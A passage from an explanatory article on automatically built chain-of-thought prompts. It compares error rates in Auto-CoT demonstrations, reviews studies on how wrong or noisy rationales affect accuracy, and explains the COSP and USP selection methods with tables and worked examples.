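Zhang and colleagues also counted the errors in the prompts that Auto-CoT built. For each dataset, they built the demonstrations three times with the acceptance rules and three times without, then averaged the number of mistakes. The third column below shows the number predicted from the zero-shot error rate, calculated as for MultiArith above.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Predicted wrong | Wrong without rules | Wrong with rules |
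|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| AddSub | 8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| AQuA | 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| SingleEq | 8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SVAMP | 8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| StrategyQA | 6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Last letters | 4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

Without the rules, the predictions are roughly right for most datasets. Across all ten, the predicted share of wrong demonstrations is 34%, and the actual share was 39%. So questions near the cluster centers don't seem to be easier for the model than other questions, even though they are the most typical.

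AddSub is the big exception, with five wrong demonstrations where the error rate predicts two. This is possibly because Auto-CoT takes one question from every cluster, however small, so a few small clusters of hard questions can supply a large part of the prompt. The three runs may also have chosen many of the same questions, so a few unlucky choices would be counted three times. Zhang and colleagues describe the counts as "wrong rationales", so they may also include some solutions with faulty reasoning but correct answers.

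The rules reduced the overall share of wrong demonstrations from 39% to 16%. They worked best on the last-letter task, where the average fell from three wrong demonstrations out of four to none. On MultiArith, only one of the 24 demonstrations from the three runs was wrong. Each dataset has too few demonstrations to give a precise error rate.

The drop is much smaller on the two commonsense datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the average fell from 3.3 wrong demonstrations out of seven to 2.7, and on StrategyQA it didn't change. This isn't surprising, because the rules require the answer to appear in the rationale only on arithmetic datasets, so on these two they mostly limit length. StrategyQA questions average fewer than 10 words, well under the 60-token limit. That leaves the limit on reasoning steps, which doesn't exclude rationales that are short but wrong.

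By the paper's own counts, the rules keep the error rate below 20% on five of the ten datasets (MultiArith, SingleEq, SVAMP, last letters and coin flip), although its text says seven. AddSub and GSM8K each had five wrong demonstrations out of 24, or 20.8%, which the paper's chart rounds down to 20%. The error rate is 25% on AQuA and above 38% on both commonsense datasets.

### The same questions with a weaker model

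All these counts are for text-davinci-002, and a weaker model would produce more errors. Wan and colleagues measured the zero-shot accuracy of two sizes of PaLM, taking one solution per question. They used prompts with five demonstrations. Multiplying the error rates by five, as before, gives the number of wrong demonstrations to expect without any filtering:

| Model | MultiArith, % correct | Wrong out of 5 | GSM8K, % correct | Wrong out of 5 |
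|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 24.5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 63.5 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 3.0 |

With the smaller model, most of the prompt would be wrong on both datasets.

Wan and colleagues also print five demonstrations that Auto-CoT chose for AddSub with code-davinci-001, another OpenAI model. All five are wrong. Two of the questions also appear, with text-davinci-002's answers, in the AddSub prompt that Zhang and colleagues published. One asks how many lemons Sally and Mary picked if Sally picked 7 and Mary picked 9. Text-davinci-002 answered 16, and code-davinci-001 answered 14. The other asks how many pennies Mary has left if she had 21 dimes and 38 pennies and her father borrowed 18 pennies. Text-davinci-002 answered 20. Code-davinci-001 added the dimes to the pennies, subtracted 18 from 18, and answered 59.

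Auto-CoT chose its demonstration questions by their embeddings, which don't depend on how well the model can solve the questions. The same question can therefore make a good demonstration with one model and a bad one with another. How much a bad demonstration lowers accuracy also varies with the model and the task.

### Errors in the published prompts

Zhang and colleagues print one full set of demonstrations for each dataset. Readers can check the arithmetic ones by hand, and the errors that got past the rules look ordinary.

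The GSM8K prompt has two wrong demonstrations out of eight, close to the average of 1.7. One is the question about Sloane's customers from the previous section, where the model gave the three-day total as the third day's count. In the other, Laurel receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at her baby shower, and 15 from her mother. The model correctly worked out that she received 48 at the shower, but then added only the 15 and left out the first 24, giving 63 instead of 87.

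The SingleEq prompt has one wrong demonstration. The question asks how many dozen baseball cards four children have in all if each has 96. The model divided 96 by 12 and answered 8, which is the number for one child. In a wrong demonstration from the SVAMP prompt, a baker makes 144 cakes, sells 71 and then makes 111 more. The question asks how many more cakes he made than he sold, which is 184. The model calculated 184 as the number of cakes he had left, then subtracted the 71 sold cakes again and answered 113.

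All four solutions passed the acceptance rules because they are short and each answer follows from the reasoning just before it. The arithmetic in three of them is also correct (48 + 15 = 63, 96 / 12 = 8, and 184 - 71 = 113). The fourth, Sloane's, omits the calculation for the third day.

The AddSub prompt, on the other hand, has no wrong answers, although the average for AddSub was 1.7. Some runs are evidently much luckier than others, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know which kind they had.

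Counting wrong answers also misses demonstrations that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. The GSM8K prompt contains a mild case. The question asks for the average age of Mia, who is 40, and Emma, who is 16 years older. The rationale starts with the incorrect statement that Mia is 16, but two sentences later it gives her age as 40 and then correctly reaches 48.

Demonstrations for multiple-choice and yes/no tasks can contain stranger errors. Wan and colleagues print some that their method, COSP, selected partly by how well repeated samples agreed. One question asks what a woodworker had to do because the wood was still rough, with "petrify", "sanded" and "warp" among the options. GPT-3 chose the correct answer, "sanded", but wrote that the woodworker first had to petrify the wood, then sand the petrified wood, and finally warp the sanded wood.

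The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM made a subtler error. Asked about conditions for people living in a homeless shelter, it correctly chose "sometimes bad", but justified this by saying that "the passage describes" their poor health, although the question included no passage.

Roughly half of the CommonsenseQA demonstrations, or three or four out of seven, would have both a correct answer and a sound rationale if the results for zero-shot chain of thought apply to them. It got 64.6% of the questions right, and Kojima and colleagues judged the rationale incorrect in 22% of the correct answers they read. The estimate may be slightly low, because some of that 22% came from the way the answers were scored.

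On yes/no questions, the answer can contradict the rationale and still be correct. Another of the GPT-3 demonstrations asks whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The rationale concludes that it was, but the model then answers no, which Wan and colleagues mark as correct.

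## How much a wrong demonstration lowers accuracy

Auto-CoT often puts one or two wrong demonstrations in its prompt, and researchers disagree widely about how much they lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith did not fall much even when half of its demonstrations were wrong. When Wan and colleagues ran Auto-CoT with a smaller model, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, it scored 9.4% on the same dataset, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot chain of thought.

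Comparing a prompt that has flawed demonstrations with one whose demonstrations are all sound shows how much the errors lower accuracy. Comparing it with zero-shot chain of thought shows whether the prompt is worth using at all, since a flawed prompt can be less accurate than a sound one but still more accurate than zero-shot.

### Half the demonstrations wrong

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of wrong demonstrations in prompts for MultiArith. When they used Auto-CoT's usual method, which takes one question from each cluster, accuracy didn't fall significantly even when 50% of the demonstrations were wrong. It fell more when they drew all the questions at random from the cluster that contained the test question.

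Misleading by similarity would produce this result. But questions from one cluster resemble both each other and the test question, and the experiment can't show which resemblance lowers accuracy. It also covers only one dataset, on which text-davinci-002 scores 78.7% without any demonstrations, so the model could have ignored every wrong demonstration and still done fairly well.

### Random labels and invalid steps

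In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 demonstrations, each a text with a label (such as a sentence and its sentiment). Replacing every label with one chosen at random usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

The experiments used 26 datasets and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested each model with two methods, picking either the label most likely given the text or the label that makes the text most likely. The paper counts each pairing of model and method as a separate model, for a total of 12.

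A random label is right half the time when there are two possible labels, so the study also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks, its score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

Replacing the input texts lowered performance more than replacing the labels. When Min and colleagues used random sentences from an unrelated source as inputs, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the kind of text it will be given, the possible labels and the format of the answer.

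Their tasks all have a short list of possible answers, which may be why the models tolerated so much error. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) reports the opposite result for tasks where the model writes free text. The researchers corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the examples they drew demonstrations from, and performance fell as the share rose. Using more demonstrations didn't help and sometimes made performance worse.

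None of this work involved rationales. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested rationales directly, using text-davinci-002 and the handwritten demonstrations for GSM8K. In one demonstration, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. They ate 35, and the task is to find how many are left. The original rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39.

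The researchers rewrote it so that the reasoning made no sense but the answer stayed correct. The new version says that the sister had 42 - 32 = 10 chocolates more than Leah, that 10 + 35 = 45, and that 45 - 6 = 39 were left. The 6 comes from nowhere. They did the same to every demonstration and tested the prompt on 800 GSM8K questions:

| Demonstrations | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
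| Original rationales | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning, correct answer | 39.5 |
| Right kind of reasoning, wrong numbers | 27.5 |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Rationale about something else entirely | 11.0 |

The model almost never imitated the invalid reasoning in the demonstrations, and when it reached a correct answer, its own reasoning was nearly always valid. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts led to the correct answer, the original prompt on 134 and the invalid one on 62.

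Wang and colleagues say that prompting with invalid rationales keeps over 80 to 90% of the performance of chain-of-thought prompting. That figure includes questions the model would have solved without any rationales. The original rationales added 33.1 points, and the invalid ones added 24.1, or about 73% as much.

The same model scored 40.7% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and no demonstrations. The samples aren't identical, but eight demonstrations with invalid reasoning seem to have helped about as much as that one sentence.

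The fourth row of the table is closer to what Auto-CoT produces, because its answers are wrong too. Its rationale for Leah's question starts from 19 and 31 chocolates instead of 32 and 42, then reasons correctly to the wrong answer, 21. Accuracy fell by 21 points, more than twice the drop from invalid reasoning. The rationales in the last row were about unrelated things, such as the length of Patricia's hair. The researchers read 20 of the model's solutions to that prompt and found that 15 had also gone off topic.

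Bad steps affected a small model more. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested two kinds of rationale for adding long numbers, both ending in the correct answer, on Llama3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. Rationales whose steps followed from the problem raised accuracy substantially, while those with unrelated steps gave no benefit and sometimes lowered it.

### Answers that don't follow from the steps

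Zhang and colleagues doubted that the results on random labels would carry over to chain-of-thought prompting. To test this, they shuffled one part of the handwritten MultiArith demonstrations at a time. In one version, for example, each demonstration kept its own question and rationale but got another demonstration's answer.

| Handwritten demonstrations | MultiArith, % correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.7 |
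| Questions shuffled | 73.8 |
| Rationales shuffled | 43.8 |
| Answers shuffled | 17.0 |

All three shuffled prompts did worse than zero-shot chain of thought (78.7%). With shuffled answers, accuracy was about the same as the 17.7% Kojima and colleagues got by giving the model only the question, so the reasoning no longer improved accuracy.

Each answer still follows from the rationale before it when the questions are shuffled, but shuffling the answers might put an answer of 39 after a rationale that arrives at 8. The model apparently learned from these mismatches that the answer need not depend on the reasoning. Auto-CoT requires the answer to appear in the rationale on most arithmetic datasets, partly because of this result.

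The shuffling test is harsh, because a real Auto-CoT prompt might have only one mismatch among eight demonstrations. Shuffling also produces stranger mismatches than a model usually does. The wrong answer in the Wendy example, 29 pastries, was at least a number from the question.

Rationales taken from other questions lowered accuracy on MultiArith by about a fifth, while irrelevant rationales lowered it on GSM8K by more than three quarters. The gap is surprising because the two kinds of error are much alike. GSM8K is the harder dataset, which may explain some of the difference. A shuffled prompt also still contains the question that each rationale belongs to, which may help the model.

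### Auto-CoT with other models

Wan and colleagues ran Auto-CoT to compare it with their own method. For both Auto-CoT and zero-shot chain of thought ("none" in the table, since it has no demonstrations), they sampled 14 solutions per question and took the most common answer. Their GPT-3 model was code-davinci-001.

| Dataset | PaLM-62B, none | PaLM-62B, Auto-CoT | PaLM-540B, none | PaLM-540B, Auto-CoT | GPT-3, none | GPT-3, Auto-CoT |
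|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 67.2 | 9.4 | 95.2 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 78.5 |
| AddSub | 69.1 | 73.2 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| SingleEq | 74.4 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 | 48.8 | 58.1 |
| GSM8K | 20.9 | 9.2 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.5 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 79.4 | 29.2 | 50.9 |
| StrategyQA | 57.2 | 59.4 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 47.8 | 55.8 |
| Average | 55.9 | 49.6 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 38.3 | 47.0 |

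Auto-CoT raised accuracy in 13 of the 18 cases. With PaLM-62B, the average fell only because of MultiArith. On the other five datasets, Auto-CoT averaged 57.6%, compared with 53.6% for zero-shot chain of thought.

Accuracy usually rises but occasionally falls sharply. PaLM-62B scored 81.0% on MultiArith with five handwritten demonstrations, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the MultiArith result. At the model's zero-shot error rate, about four of Auto-CoT's five demonstrations would be wrong. Wan and colleagues don't print the five that Auto-CoT chose, so it's unclear what the model copied from them.

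The paper does print the five demonstrations for AddSub with GPT-3, where accuracy fell from 43.5% to 31.9%, and all five are wrong. The previous section described two of them. In a third, a park has 33 oak trees and workers cut down 18. The model calculated 15 - 18 = -3, wrote that there would be 3 new trees, and answered 30. In a fourth, the question is how many Pokemon cards Sally has after starting with 27, receiving 41 and buying 20. The model repeated the question and answered 27.

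In the fifth, Jake's first cat needs 0.5 cans of food a day and both cats together need 0.9, so the second cat needs 0.4. The model described how to work this out but never did so, and answered 0.9. That number doesn't appear in the rationale, so Auto-CoT's rule for arithmetic datasets should have rejected the solution. Perhaps Wan and colleagues didn't apply the rule, or applied it differently. If so, their results may make Auto-CoT look worse than it is.

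Their version also used five demonstrations on the arithmetic datasets instead of the usual eight, and Sentence-T5 instead of Sentence-BERT as the embedding model. The researchers expected the new embedding model to help Auto-CoT if anything, but it would have changed the clusters and therefore the chosen questions. Outputs stopped at 128 tokens, half the original limit, on every dataset except GSM8K. The results have no error bars, so we can't tell whether another set of five demonstrations would have scored 9% or 70% on MultiArith.

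With a single solution per question, PaLM-62B averaged 37.0% with zero-shot chain of thought and 46.9% with Auto-CoT. Voting over several solutions added 19 points to zero-shot chain of thought but less than 3 to Auto-CoT, which put zero-shot chain of thought ahead.

On MultiArith, voting raised the zero-shot score from 24.5% to 67.2%, but raised the Auto-CoT score only from 9.2% to 9.4%. Voting can't help if the demonstrations make nearly every sample fail.

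### Correct answers with bad steps

The experiments so far mostly use tasks that the model could do reasonably well by itself. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) includes tasks that it couldn't. Its dataset, NoRa, has 26,391 questions. The demonstrations all have correct answers, but their rationales contain extra steps that are irrelevant or inaccurate.

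One task is addition in base 9, where each column carries at 9 instead of 10. To add 86 and 57, we first add 6 + 7 to get thirteen, which is 9 + 4, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 is fourteen, which is 9 + 5, so we write 5 and carry 1. The answer is 154.

In the corrupted version, "13 + 8 = 21" appears after the first sum and "5 + 9 = 14" near the end. Both are true in ordinary arithmetic but irrelevant to this calculation. The other steps don't use them, so a careful reader could cross them out and have a correct demonstration.

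The model, GPT-3.5, didn't manage this. The table shows its accuracy when given three demonstrations with a low, medium or high number of inaccurate steps. For base 9, this meant 2, 4 or 6 extra steps in a rationale that originally had 8 steps.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 23.2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
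| Commands to actions | 8.8 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 26.1 | 22.7 |
| Commands to actions, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 28.3 |

(The two command tasks ask the model to translate phrases such as "turn around right" into a sequence of moves. The family task asks questions like who an aunt's sister's mother is.)

Two inaccurate steps per demonstration halved the accuracy on base-9 addition, and six lowered it below what the model scored with no demonstrations. Irrelevant steps, such as a remark about the number of oceans on Earth, did less harm. The model still scored 26.6% with a high level of irrelevant steps.

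Accuracy also fell when Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0, from 61.0% with clean demonstrations to 29.7% at the low level and 5.0% at the high level. The drop therefore doesn't require the randomness of sampling at their other setting, a temperature of 1, which could have made the model less steady.

More demonstrations helped only if they were mostly sound. Going from one demonstration to five raised base-9 accuracy from 24.8% to 50.5% with clean rationales, and from 17.5% to 25.6% with the low level of inaccurate steps. At the high level, accuracy fell from 11.3% to 5.7%.

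The researchers also repeated the shuffling test and found much smaller losses. On base-9 addition, shuffling the answers lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 35.7%, and shuffling the questions lowered it by less than a percentage point. They conclude that shuffled demonstrations are still better than none. This is true of four tasks, but on family relations all three shuffled prompts scored slightly below the 40.0% the model got without demonstrations.

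A shuffled base-9 prompt still contains three correct explanations of how to carry at 9, even if each follows the wrong question. This might explain why shuffling lowered accuracy so little. Inaccurate steps, however, corrupt the explanations, which are what the model needed from the prompt.

### Studies that vary the amount of error

Two more recent experiments control the dose more carefully, though neither repeats Zhang and colleagues' test with a range of shares.

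Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, put an error in every demonstration and varied the number of demonstrations. One version kept the rationale and changed the answer, and the other kept the answer and damaged the rationale, for example by swapping plus with minus and multiplication with division. They tested open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, the coin task and questions about dates.

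With four or five demonstrations, neither kind of damage changed accuracy much. With 40, accuracy on GSM8K and the date questions fell by about half. The researchers think this happens because a model relies on its training when it sees only a few demonstrations and gives more weight to the prompt as their number grows.

The first result is hard to reconcile with the shuffled answers on MultiArith, where eight mismatched demonstrations lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 91.7% to 17.0%. The models in the 2025 study are newer and were probably trained on many more worked solutions. If that explains the difference, prompts of the size Auto-CoT uses have become safer on familiar tasks.

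Accuracy fell more steeply on the coin task than on the other tasks. The coin task's only answers are yes and no, so every changed answer was the reverse of the correct one, and the model learned to reverse its own answers. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the rationales were damaged but the answers were correct. The wrong answers on GSM8K were random numbers, so the model had no rule like reversal to learn.

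Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied the share of altered demonstrations in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, but all the demonstrations were correct. They gave models 32 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and altered anywhere from none to all of them. An altered sentence might say that the writer "can't say" the film is wonderful, with the label changed to negative to match.

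Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell as the share of demonstrations with reversals rose, sometimes below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when a prompt is full of reversals, the model starts to reverse sentences that don't need it. They also added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles, to math problems without changing the solutions. These altered demonstrations could also lower accuracy. The losses were largest for smaller models, harder tasks and higher shares of altered demonstrations.

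Some of the harm from wrong demonstrations in the earlier results may therefore come from their being a poor match for the test question, and correct demonstrations that match just as poorly might do similar harm. Checking demonstrations against a perfect answer key also wouldn't catch every harmful one.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether the model could already do the task. Text-davinci-002 could solve a good share of GSM8K by itself, so it could still reason correctly about the next question after a nonsensical rationale about chocolates. Wang and colleagues found that none of their changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on this kind of reasoning. GPT-3.5 could hardly do base-9 addition without help, so it had to take the method from the demonstrations, including the parts that were wrong.

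Model strength matters partly because stronger models know more tasks. On an unfamiliar task, a stronger model can lose more accuracy than a weaker one because it gains more from clean demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues also tested Gemini-Pro, which scored 12.7% on base-9 addition without demonstrations and 88.0% with clean ones. The medium level of inaccurate steps lowered its accuracy by 66.8 points. Llama2-70B lost at most 2.2 points on any of the three tasks tested, but it had learned little from the clean demonstrations (it scored 4.9% on base 9 with them).

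Unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain the collapse on MultiArith, however, because PaLM-62B could solve two thirds of those questions with voting. The kind of error probably matters more here. According to Wan and colleagues, large models tend to make small mistakes, such as one wrong sum, while smaller models also repeat themselves, write gibberish or badly misread the question. A wrong sum is hard to copy because the next question has different numbers, but a model can copy repetition on any question.

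In one example, PaLM-62B correctly answered the question about Henry's 19 dollars after a sound demonstration about video games. When the demonstration's sentences were repeated several times, the model wrote "He had 11 dollars" over and over and never solved the problem. The repetitive demonstration still gave the correct answer to its own question, so an answer key would have accepted both versions.

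The same example suggests why a mixed prompt can be safe. The demonstration that kept halving its result led the model to halve Henry's money down to 0. With the sound demonstration placed after it, the model answered 19. This is only one question, and the sound demonstration's position just before it may also have helped. But the result fits with Auto-CoT's tolerance of 50% errors and with the poor result on AddSub, where all five demonstrations were wrong.

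A model is more likely to copy from a demonstration that resembles the test question, even when the demonstration is right. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes this in models trained to reason at length. One demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, which helped solve that problem. The test question also used the digits 1 to 8 but was about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the two groups and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. That is true if the number uses each digit once, but the model took it from the demonstration instead of working it out from the rules for divisibility.

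It also matters whether the model can distinguish the wrong answers from the correct ones. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) showed models incorrect answers side by side with correct ones. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each rationale scored the resulting rationales well above those from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Building such a prompt requires the correct answers, so Auto-CoT can't use this method unchanged.

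These factors tend to occur together. A model that can't do a task alone will write more wrong demonstrations for it, make cruder mistakes in them, and depend on them more when it answers. GSM8K was the hardest of the six datasets for all of Wan and colleagues' models except the largest. On that dataset, Auto-CoT's demonstrations cut PaLM-62B's accuracy by more than half and GPT-3's by about a third. PaLM-540B, which could already solve 68.5% of the questions, gained 3 percentage points.

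## Keeping the answers on which repeated samples agree

Auto-CoT's rules test whether a solution is short and finished, but not whether the model would reach the same answer again. COSP (Consistency-based Self-Adaptive Prompting) tests this by having the model solve each question several times, then builds the prompt from questions on which the answers agree. Wan and colleagues introduced COSP in the paper that reported Auto-CoT's collapse on MultiArith with PaLM-62B. With the same model, COSP scored 85.0% on MultiArith.

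Like any vote, this method can fail when repeated samples give the same wrong answer. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, COSP ranks that question among its best candidates.

### How COSP builds a prompt

Like Auto-CoT, COSP starts from a list of questions without answers.

1. Sample m solutions to each question with zero-shot chain of thought. Wan and colleagues used m = 7.
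2. Find the most common answer to each question, and discard the solutions that reached a different one.
3. Discard solutions that look bad. These are arithmetic solutions with no numbers, solutions in which the model asks itself new questions, and solutions with fewer than 5 tokens or more than 10 phrases.
4. Give each question a score H, the normalized entropy of its m answers. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they all differ.
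5. Give each remaining solution a score R for how much it repeats itself.
6. Take the solution with the lowest H + 0.2R as the first demonstration.
7. Take the solution with the lowest H + 0.2R + 0.2S as the next one, where S is its similarity to the closest demonstration already chosen. Repeat until there are K demonstrations (usually five), with no question used twice.
8. Put the demonstrations before each test question, sample m more solutions, and take the most common answer from both rounds together.

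The formula for normalized entropy is

H = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ] / log m

where n is the number of different answers and each p is the share of samples that gave one of them. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Taken literally, seven different answers would then score −1 and seven identical ones 0, and since COSP looks for the lowest score, it would fill the prompt with the questions the model was least sure about. The rest of the paper makes clear that this is a misprint.

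To get R, COSP splits a solution into Q phrases at its punctuation marks, embeds each phrase, and averages the similarity of every pair:

R = 2 / (Q(Q − 1)) × the sum of cos(a, b) over all pairs of phrases a and b

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The penalty addresses cases like Henry's 11 dollars, where a correct but repetitive demonstration sent PaLM-62B into a loop. S also uses cosine similarity, but between whole demonstrations.

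Before adding the terms, COSP rescales each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates. Wan and colleagues set the weight of 0.2 in advance and didn't tune it.

On an easy dataset many questions will have H = 0, so R and S determine which of them enter the prompt. The repetition penalty misses some repetition. One demonstration that COSP chose for SingleEq with GPT-3 works out how many pennies Sam has left, then repeats the whole solution as comments in a computer program.

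### Scoring seven samples

If five of seven samples give one answer and the other two each give a different one, the shares are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. With natural logarithms, the numerator is 0.240 + 0.278 + 0.278 = 0.796. Dividing by log 7, which is 1.946, gives H = 0.41.

| How the seven answers split | Share of the majority | H |
|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 100% | 0 |
| 6–1 | 86% | 0.21 |
| 5–2 | 71% | 0.31 |
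| 4–3 | 57% | 0.35 |
| 5–1–1 | 71% | 0.41 |
| 4–2–1 | 57% | 0.49 |
| All different | 14% | 1 |

A 4–3 split gets a better score than a 5–1–1 split, although fewer samples support its majority answer. This is because entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and a 4–3 split has only two distinct answers. This ranking seems wrong for choosing demonstrations, because in a 4–3 split another answer is nearly as common as the one COSP would keep.

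How much agreement to require probably matters little when there are hundreds of questions and only five demonstrations to choose, since questions with unanimous answers can fill every place. A hard dataset may not have enough of these questions. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) looked at 9,218 problems on which at most six of eight attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, agreed. On 28% of them, no answer got half the votes. On the rest, the most common answer was right only 69% of the time.

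The scores also depend on how many answers are possible. With seven samples, a yes/no question can't score above 0.35, the score for a 4–3 split. Agreement by luck is also much more common on yes/no questions. A model that answered at random would give the same answer all seven times on one yes/no question in 64, or about 31 in a set of 2,000, which is more than enough to fill a prompt. With five options, this would happen on one question in 15,625.

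### Results with PaLM and GPT-3

COSP takes seven samples per question in each of two rounds, for the same total of 14 that Wan and colleagues gave the other methods. The table shows COSP's accuracy, with the change from zero-shot chain of thought in brackets, next to the accuracy with five handwritten demonstrations.

| Dataset | PaLM-62B, COSP | Handwritten | PaLM-540B, COSP | Handwritten | GPT-3, COSP | Handwritten |
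|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 85.0 (+17.8) | 81.0 | 98.8 (+3.6) | 96.0 | 80.7 (+30.4) | 60.7 |
| AddSub | 78.9 (+9.8) | 72.4 | 89.9 (+1.0) | 86.6 | 61.5 (+18.0) | 63.3 |
| SingleEq | 78.7 (+4.3) | 79.8 | 90.4 (+1.8) | 89.2 | 64.8 (+16.0) | 65.9 |
| GSM8K | 30.2 (+9.3) | 30.3 | 71.9 (+3.4) | 64.3 | 8.7 (−1.5) | 16.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.2 (+13.7) | 66.8 | 76.4 (+2.2) | 80.7 | 55.4 (+26.2) | 53.0 |
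| StrategyQA | 64.7 (+7.5) | 67.9 | 75.2 (+9.2) | 81.4 | 52.8 (+5.0) | 55.4 |
| Average | 66.3 (+10.4) | 66.4 | 83.8 (+3.5) | 83.0 | 54.0 (+15.7) | 52.6 |

With PaLM-62B, the average rose from 55.9% to 66.3%, almost the same as with five handwritten demonstrations. COSP beat zero-shot chain of thought in 17 of the 18 cases. It beat the handwritten demonstrations in only eight, but the averages are close with all three models.

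The filter worked on AddSub with GPT-3. All five of COSP's printed demonstrations have correct answers, while all five of Auto-CoT's have wrong ones. GPT-3 got 43.5% of these questions right without demonstrations, so its answers to five randomly picked questions would all be correct less than 2% of the time.

The exception is GSM8K with GPT-3, where accuracy fell from 10.2% to 8.7%. At 10% accuracy about nine in ten candidates are wrong, and Wan and colleagues print four of the demonstrations that COSP chose, of which three are wrong:

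- Two thirds of Jana's puppies are Pomeranians, a third of the Pomeranians are girls, and there are 6 Pomeranian girls. How many puppies does she have? The model decided that all her puppies were Pomeranians and answered 6. The answer is 27.
- One person can paint half a house in 5 days. How many hours would 5 people need for a whole house? The model answered 5, and the answer is 48.
- Firefighters raise $2,100 of their $6,300 goal in the first 3 hours. How many hours will they need in total? The model divided 6,300 by 2,100 and answered 3, when the answer is 9.

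Each wrong answer is also a number in the question. That may be one reason the samples agreed, since a number in the question is an easy thing for several failed attempts to land on. (Supplying a few labeled examples in the first round restored COSP's advantage on this dataset.)

COSP did better than Auto-CoT in 11 of the 12 arithmetic cases but in only two of the six commonsense ones. CommonsenseQA has five options per question and StrategyQA has two. The results are therefore roughly what to expect if agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer when there are few possible answers.

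A variant called COSP+ gives each test question five to eight demonstrations, with more for questions on which the first-round answers disagreed. With PaLM-62B, it gained up to 1.2 points on five datasets but lost 2 points on GSM8K. Wan and colleagues attributed the loss to errors in the extra demonstrations, which come from further down the ranking.

The experiments don't compare COSP with a prompt built from randomly chosen majority answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of COSP's gain comes from picking low-entropy questions and how much comes from having any reasonable demonstrations.

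### Extending the idea to labels and summaries

Two summaries of the same article almost never match word for word, so COSP can't score them by counting identical answers. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (USP; Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with three, one for each kind of task, and picks the candidates with the highest scores.

For **classification**, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the model answers each question once. USP scores the answer by summing P log P over the options, where P is the probability the model assigned to each option. The score reaches its maximum of 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option.

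A model may be more confident in some labels than others, so USP takes about the same number of demonstrations for each label. If the model never chose a label such as "not sure", USP takes the questions where that label's probability was higher than on other questions and uses the label as their answer. Those demonstrations may well be wrong, since the model gave another label a higher probability.

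For **short answers**, such as trivia or arithmetic, the score is the negative entropy, −H, calculated from six samples. The paper gets this sign wrong too, this time by adding a minus sign that makes the formula ordinary entropy, although USP selects for the highest score.

For **long answers**, such as summaries, the score is the average ROUGE between every pair of six samples. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases two texts share. USP also discards questions with outlying high scores (more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile), because the model sometimes carried on writing the article instead of summarizing it, and its samples then agreed very closely.

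USP needs only 64 unlabeled questions to build its demonstrations, so the first round takes at most 384 samples per task. In the second round, the model answers each test question once, at temperature 0. The experiments included the comparison missing from the COSP paper, which draws the demonstrations from the pool at random and keeps everything else the same.

| Tasks | No demonstrations | Random from the pool | USP | Human-labeled |
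|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classification tasks, % correct | 68.2 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
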